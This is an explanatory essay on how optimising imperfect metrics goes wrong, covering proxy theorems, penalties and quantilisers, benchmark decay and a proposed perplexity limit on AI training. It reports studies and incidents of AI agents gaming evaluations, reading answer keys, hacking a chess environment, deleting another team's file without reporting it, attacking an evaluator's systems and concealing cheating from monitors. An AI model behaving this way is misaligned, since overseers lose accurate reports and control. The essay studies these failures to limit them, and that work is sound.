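Wahi models prompt changes with a method that can shift the answers in only one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With metric A, this limit keeps the method away from the worst answers, and the true value ends at 0.60. With metric B, the true value ends at 0.04.

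Distance does limit how much worse the errors can get. If the metric's errors all lie within a range of width M, a shift of k nats can change the average error by at most M × √(k/2). Metric B's errors range from −0.05 to 0.90, so a shift of 0.69 nats can add at most 0.56 to the average error, and it adds 0.46. This is only an upper limit, so a shift over a long distance may still add little error.

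The length of an edit doesn't measure the distance either, because one new line in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a model that looked for defects. An AI judge accepted the model's reasoning in 23.1% of cases before the change and 80.0% after it. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects. This fits the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, because copying phrases is much easier than reasoning better.

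*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an even cruder case. The optimiser was supposed to improve an AI judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the new version. For example, if the correct ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, the judge is wrong by 1.33 on average. Rating everything 3 is wrong by only 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish good code from bad.

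### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent that can run programs and search the internet has more ways to get a good score than a model that only writes answers. In one of Wahi's tests, agents passed all 47 contract-analysis cases by reading answer keys they could access. Without the keys, they passed 32 (68.1%). NIST, the US standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent passes a test using information it wasn't meant to have.

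A dataset from METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI agents, includes 103 examples of agents trying, unprompted, to bypass or ignore the limits of a task. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond what it was supposed to do and took some step to hide it.

Users' complaints suggest that reward hacking is a small part of what goes wrong with AI agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 1,566 as overeagerness. The reports are unverified, and users may not notice when an agent has fooled a check. Developers also have an incentive to cheat, and DebugML found widespread cheating by developers on a leading test of agents.

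Catalogues show that agents do these things, but measuring how often requires running the same test many times. Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program too strong for them to beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports, from the latest version of Palisade's paper, that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally. The older, less capable o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

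### Cheating rates in 2026

Later tests don't show the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with rules about what they could attack, and counted any violation as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports the rates over 475 runs per model. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

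If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the differences between models from the same developer may be due to chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finds no clear link between capability and cheating, and suggests that training methods matter a great deal. Its figures are minimum estimates, because the AI monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

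In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a share of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

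Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. By the simplest metric, space freed, the run was a success.

Gray Swan's results are strong evidence against the claim that capability alone leads to exploitation. If it did, we would expect GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, to cheat more than Flash, which belongs to Google's line of lighter, cheaper models. But the results don't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in who trained them and how.

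The task matters too. A capable agent can often do an ordinary task honestly, so it has less to gain from a shortcut. But Palisade's chess game offered no honest way to win, and a configuration error made the task in AISI's most extreme case impossible. The model in that case ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

Gray Swan's figure also loses information, because it is an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats rarely in many scenarios, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone who wants to use the agent for a task like the one in that scenario would need to know which is true.

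### Ability, training pressure and disposition

An agent exploits a flaw only if it finds the flaw and then uses it. Suppose a weak agent finds a shortcut in 20% of tasks and takes 90% of the shortcuts it finds, so it cheats in 18% of tasks. A stronger agent that finds a shortcut in 90% of tasks but takes only 1% of those shortcuts cheats in 0.9% of tasks. A more capable agent can therefore cheat less if it is sufficiently less inclined to take the shortcuts it finds. That inclination depends heavily on what training has rewarded.

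Training can teach a model to exploit flaws in its metric without anyone intending it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four flawed training environments in which models consistently learned to exploit the flaws under ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat. In an Anthropic experiment reported by The Decoder, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards. After training in real programming environments, the model cheated and also began to consider harmful goals, which nobody had rewarded.

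In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a related disposition. They call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which may happen without any belief about a grader, as when a model skips difficult software tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may also behave well, as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

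They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. The *grader gap* is the percentage of programs in which the first copy uses the style minus the percentage for the second. If the first copy uses it in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the graders' preference, and a negative one that it tends to follow the leadership's. Opposing the two preferences matters because a model that read only that graders liked a style might assume that users liked it too.

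The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. The researchers also tested whether the model would break a promise when that was the only way to complete a task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

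A model also becomes more capable over such a run, so this result can't fully separate the effect of ability from that of training pressure. Another of their comparisons comes closer to separating them. It used a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards. The copy's grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model, which is the same size. The gap grew much less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which had also learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

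Gray Swan's results are compatible with the view that failure is certain under enough optimisation. The theorems supporting that view are about an optimiser that maximises the metric, and a released model isn't necessarily maximising its score on Gray Swan's tasks. The optimisation that concerns people who hold this view happens during training, where developers may also penalise cheating that they detect. A low cheating rate could then mean that a model avoids cheating in general, or only where it expects a grader to notice. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

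Asking the models doesn't settle the matter. In AISI's tests, models asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Some may have misunderstood the rules. In August 2026, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both seen models hack real organisations during routine pre-release testing. In the incident AISI was investigating, researchers weren't sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

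Even if more capable models don't cheat more often, their cheating may do more damage. A model that cheats a tenth as often as another still does twice as much harm if each instance is 20 times as bad. AISI expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its checks before release hadn't revealed how severe the misbehaviour was, and that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

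## Can the metric be repaired, or the pressure limited, in time?

Developers who catch a model exploiting its reward can correct the reward or optimise it less, and schools, hospitals and sports federations have much the same choice. A correction helps only if somebody notices the fault before it has done much damage. Weaker optimisation can help even if nobody finds the fault, but it gives up some of the good that stronger optimisation would have done.

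### Choosing a new metric at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising an incomplete metric can do unlimited harm, assuming that nobody changes the metric. They also analysed a version in which the designer checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the metric, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. In this version, each metric can still count only some of the attributes that matter.

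The designer should include in the metric the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value gained from one more unit of resources. In the content platform example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the higher an attribute already is, the more resources it takes to raise it further. The lowest attributes are therefore the most sensitive.

Suppose ad revenue is at 3, engagement quality at 4, diversity at 5 and well-being at 7.07. This uses the whole budget, and the total value is 19.07. The designer makes revenue and engagement the metric. The optimiser might take resources from diversity until revenue, engagement and diversity are all at 4.08, which raises the total to 19.32. If the designer left this metric in place permanently, the total would end up at 14.1.

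By their Theorem 3, when the metric counts the most sensitive attributes, any small enough move that raises the metric also raises the true value, because it shifts resources from attributes where they are worth less to attributes where they are worth more. Repeatedly choosing the most sensitive attributes gives steady gains, but only under several conditions.

The optimiser must not waste resources, because one that did could wreck well-being for a tiny rise in revenue. The only safe response to such an optimiser is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3). The world must also change slowly enough between two checks that the counted attributes are still the ones that matter most (Proposition 4). The guarantee no longer holds when too many attributes tie for most sensitive. In the example, this happens when the total reaches 19.32, short of the best possible 20, because three attributes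 are then tied and the metric can count only two.

If the optimiser can leave every uncounted attribute unchanged, raising the metric always raises value (Proposition 2). The designer can then reach the best possible state by counting the most and the least sensitive attributes in each round (Proposition 5). From the same starting point, the first round would bring revenue and well-being to 5.43 each, for a total of 19.86, and the second would raise the total to 19.97. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system leave a long and partly unknown list of things alone.

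The designer also has to observe the state of every attribute, including those outside the metric. This requirement is awkward, since the platform's designers left well-being out because it was so hard to measure. The result is more useful when measurement is possible but expensive. A platform could survey its users' well-being twice a year, but not every time it ranks a post.

Regular revision also weakens the argument by Marklund and colleagues that a safe metric needs an impractical amount of information. Their minimum applies to a metric that the designer writes in advance. In the earlier example with a thousand boxes of outcomes, the designer needed about 4,000 bits, but would need only about 4 bits after waiting to see which box is open. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could keep learning what people want by asking them and acting on their feedback, but they leave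 open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

### Making a metric harder to aim at

A metric that is hard to exploit needs fewer repairs. Manheim's advice in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* includes using several measures, keeping some of them secret, choosing some at random, and leaving part of the judgement until after the work is done, though all of these have drawbacks.

Several measures take more work to collect than one, and people may concentrate on whichever is easiest to raise. A pupil who can earn the same ten points from spelling or from reasoning will probably practise spelling.

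Randomisation would help with the mathematics test that covers three-quarters of the year's material. Teachers who knew the topics could shift effort towards them and raise scores by 10% without any increase in total learning. If the examiners picked the topics at random after the teaching was over, the same shift would on average leave scores unchanged. But each result would depend partly on luck, which is unpleasant for pupils and expensive if teachers want compensation for the risk.

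Keeping a marking scheme secret stops pupils from planning around it, but it also stops them from learning what the teacher wants, and it can protect bad markers. Figure skating tried anonymous judging and gave it up. Secrecy is also much less useful against AI training and best-of-n selection, because both need only the scores, not the method used to calculate them.

An employer who decides bonuses after the work is done can reward good work that no one thought to list and refuse to reward a trick. Employees then have to trust the employer's judgement and memory, and an employer with favourites can easily abuse that trust. As Porter's history of quantification suggests, institutions often adopt fixed metrics because people lack this trust.

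### Replacing worn-out benchmarks

AI researchers mostly discard their metrics instead of repairing them. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models, and Understanding AI describes its life cycle using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, and random guessing would score 25%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, but two years later GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorised the answers can't score much above 93%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

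No one had to game MMLU for it to stop distinguishing between good models. Once they all score around 90%, models of very different ability get similar scores, just as hard and extremely hard gymnastics routines could both get a perfect 10.

SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check whether models can fix real problems in software projects, had worse faults. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults make each other worse because, if a test accepts only a fix that closely resembles the original, a model that remembers the original passes while one that works out an equally good fix fails.

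In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released a different kind of test, *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades a change by whether the project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the software, would merge it. A maintainer may reject working code that is unreadable or alters things it shouldn't, so this standard covers much that automatic tests leave out. It also relies more on judgement, and anything that stands in for the maintainer's judgement is another metric that developers can optimise.

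Replacing benchmarks quickly matters for safety as well as prestige. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that the leading companies justify releasing models partly by citing upper limits on the risk. A test can't establish such a limit once a model gets nearly everything right, because nobody knows how much harder the problems would have to be before the model failed. The post suggests using unsolved problems, whose answers a model can't have memorised. But such problems are difficult to grade, and each one loses this advantage once somebody solves it.

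### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Developers can limit the pressure by stopping training early. Stopping too late allows overoptimisation, while stopping too early loses part of the benefit, as happened with Karwowski and colleagues' cautious stopping rule.

Another method subtracts a penalty when a system departs from a trusted way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how large the penalty needs to be. They start from the idea that designers choose a metric because it goes with the true reward in the behaviour they are used to. The strength of this link is the correlation r, measured over everything the trusted system does. If gains are in standard deviations, the gain in true reward over the trusted system is at least

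(gain in metric − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. It is the average, over the new behaviour, of how many times more common each situation and action has become, minus 1. If r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and the metric rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.40. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.08, so the same rise in the metric no longer guarantees an improvement.

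Developers of language models usually penalise KL divergence instead, which rises much less in response to rare extremes. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a model gave an absurdly overrated answer once in 100,000 cases. Its KL divergence was only about 0.0003 nats, but its χ² divergence was about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure where a system's actions lead as well as how unusual each action is. In their insulin simulation, the metric puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the trusted one in any single decision, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

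They tested the penalty in simulations that Pan and colleagues had used to study reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Trusted system | Trained on the metric, no penalty | Trained on the metric with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
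| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the disasters in the third column. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted system in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic one. The usual penalty, on the KL divergence of individual actions, produced no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations.

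These results slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that worked best according to the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The formula gives a starting point, but it requires an estimate of r. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the method on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Training with the penalty raised the score from 16.37 to 16.94, while training without it lowered the score to 9.16. They didn't train directly on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

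### Quantilisers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, which limits optimisation without needing an estimate of r. It scores and ranks everything a trusted source might produce, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random, weighting each option by how likely the source is to produce it.

Suppose again that one essay in a hundred is pure padding, which is worth nothing but gets full marks. The other essays have true values spread evenly from 0 to 9.9, and the marks rank them correctly.

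| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a padded essay | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 2% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 7.8 |
| 2% | 50% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 100% | 0 |

Keeping the top 10% of essays nearly doubles the average value, but keeping only the top 1% destroys it. Someone who could recognise padding would get a value of 9.9 by choosing the best honest essay, so even a well-chosen quantiliser gives up some value.

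A quantiliser that keeps the top fraction q of a trusted source's actions can't make any outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that source. If the trusted source causes a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that keeps the top 1% will cause it at most once in 10,000 attempts. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster would be. Best-of-n selection has a similar safeguard when n is small, because it can't make any outcome more than n times as likely.

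The protection depends on the quality of the trusted source, and it weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. A quantiliser that keeps the top half of the source's actions at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,024 times as likely as it would be under the source alone.

The same limit rules out most brilliant but unusual actions. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its famous 37th move with a probability of about one in 10,000. A quantiliser that kept the top 1% of human moves would have played it at most 1% of the time. This matters little if a developer wants a system to behave as people do, only somewhat better, but a system meant to find a new cure for cancer may lose most of its usefulness.

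### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues proved that some optimisation can be better than none even when the metric contains very little information. Their limited agent weighs a higher score against the KL divergence from a starting behaviour, which is the best available without any knowledge of the world or the goal. By their Theorem 3, for any positive number of bits, there is a metric containing at most that much information, and a level of pressure, that together produce a better average result than the starting behaviour. They call this *Goldilocks' Law* because the pressure has to be neither too weak nor too strong.

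The only extra condition is that some of the equally promising starting behaviours may turn out better than others. A metric with even a little information about which are better can then nudge the agent towards them, and a gentle enough nudge doesn't lead to catastrophe.

This is encouraging but hard to use. The theorem doesn't identify the metric or the right amount of pressure, and the gain could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting a system's capability also limits the good it can do. A company whose competitors use more pressure will find it hard to settle for a small, safe gain.

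### The dispute over a perplexity limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way round that last problem in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies would compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

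A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, this means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

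Perplexity is attractive partly because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But using it as a limit reverses the usual incentive, because a company that wants a more capable model would gain by making the model's measured performance look worse.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan objected that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text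 almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

OpenAI's history supports Kaplan here. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. It has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might slow progress more now than it would have then.

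Kaplan also thinks companies could evade a limit with almost no downside by changing their training so that perplexity gets worse but the model doesn't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. A subtler version would also work. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each of those a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its log-perplexity rises by about 0.1. That would take a model from 0.68, which is inside Pachocki's window, to 0.78, which would look safe.

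Larsen and colleagues think auditors would catch anything this crude by inspecting the training data and code, or by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about subtler changes that a company might make for honest reasons, such as a new training objective.

Even honest companies can't yet compare their figures. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Manheim (posting as Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as one token has a log-perplexity of 1.39 per token, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a log-perplexity of 0.69 per token, although its prediction is no better. Measuring perplexity per letter on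 the same text would remove the difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could provide a shared set of texts fairly easily.

Kaplan's last objection is harder to answer. A limit on pretraining gives companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended goals. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers and tests describes the same problem, but here the measurable part of the work is penalised instead of rewarded, so effort moves into the rest.

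In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the rate of progress among models whose weights anyone can download. Those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't confident that it would hold, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would try harder elsewhere.

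Halving the speed would still be a large effect, so these objections are stronger reasons to add to the proposal than to reject it. Pachocki himself mentioned other measurements and listed the neglect of later training among the difficulties. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Those additions would fill the largest gap, but companies could game them too, for example by training a capable model to do badly on an ability test. A wider set of measures makes gaming harder, but auditors are still needed.

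Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because they expect companies to amend a flawed standard once somebody catches them gaming it. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. If the agreement then collapsed, or someone stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods too.

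### Narrow metrics or richer judgement?

In October 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu argued for narrower metrics that are harder to game. Merge decisions by maintainers and bonuses based on a supervisor's opinion take the opposite approach and rely on broad judgement, which is harder to define precisely.

Evidence from policing and AI judges gives some support to the narrow approach. New York's police found it much easier to reclassify a theft than to hide a murder. An AI judge meant to assess a model's reasoning as a whole accepted far more of it once the model used vocabulary the judge favoured. A broad judgement covers more of the target, but it gives an optimiser more ways to impress the judge without doing better work.

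But a metric that is impossible to falsify can still do harm through what it omits. The English hospital where some eye patients lost their sight waiting for follow-up appointments really had met its target for new appointments. Narrow metrics are therefore safest when the things they leave out can't get much worse, or when somebody checks those things separately. Where neither is true, a broad judgement is probably better even though it is easier to manipulate, especially if the optimiser is weak or the judge can look closely at a few cases.

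Pachocki's proposal uses both. Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because the limit is a definite number. Companies would have to stop when they reached that number, but somebody would have to judge whether they understood their models well enough to continue. Pachocki doesn't specify who, and every company waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to say that it understood its models well enough.
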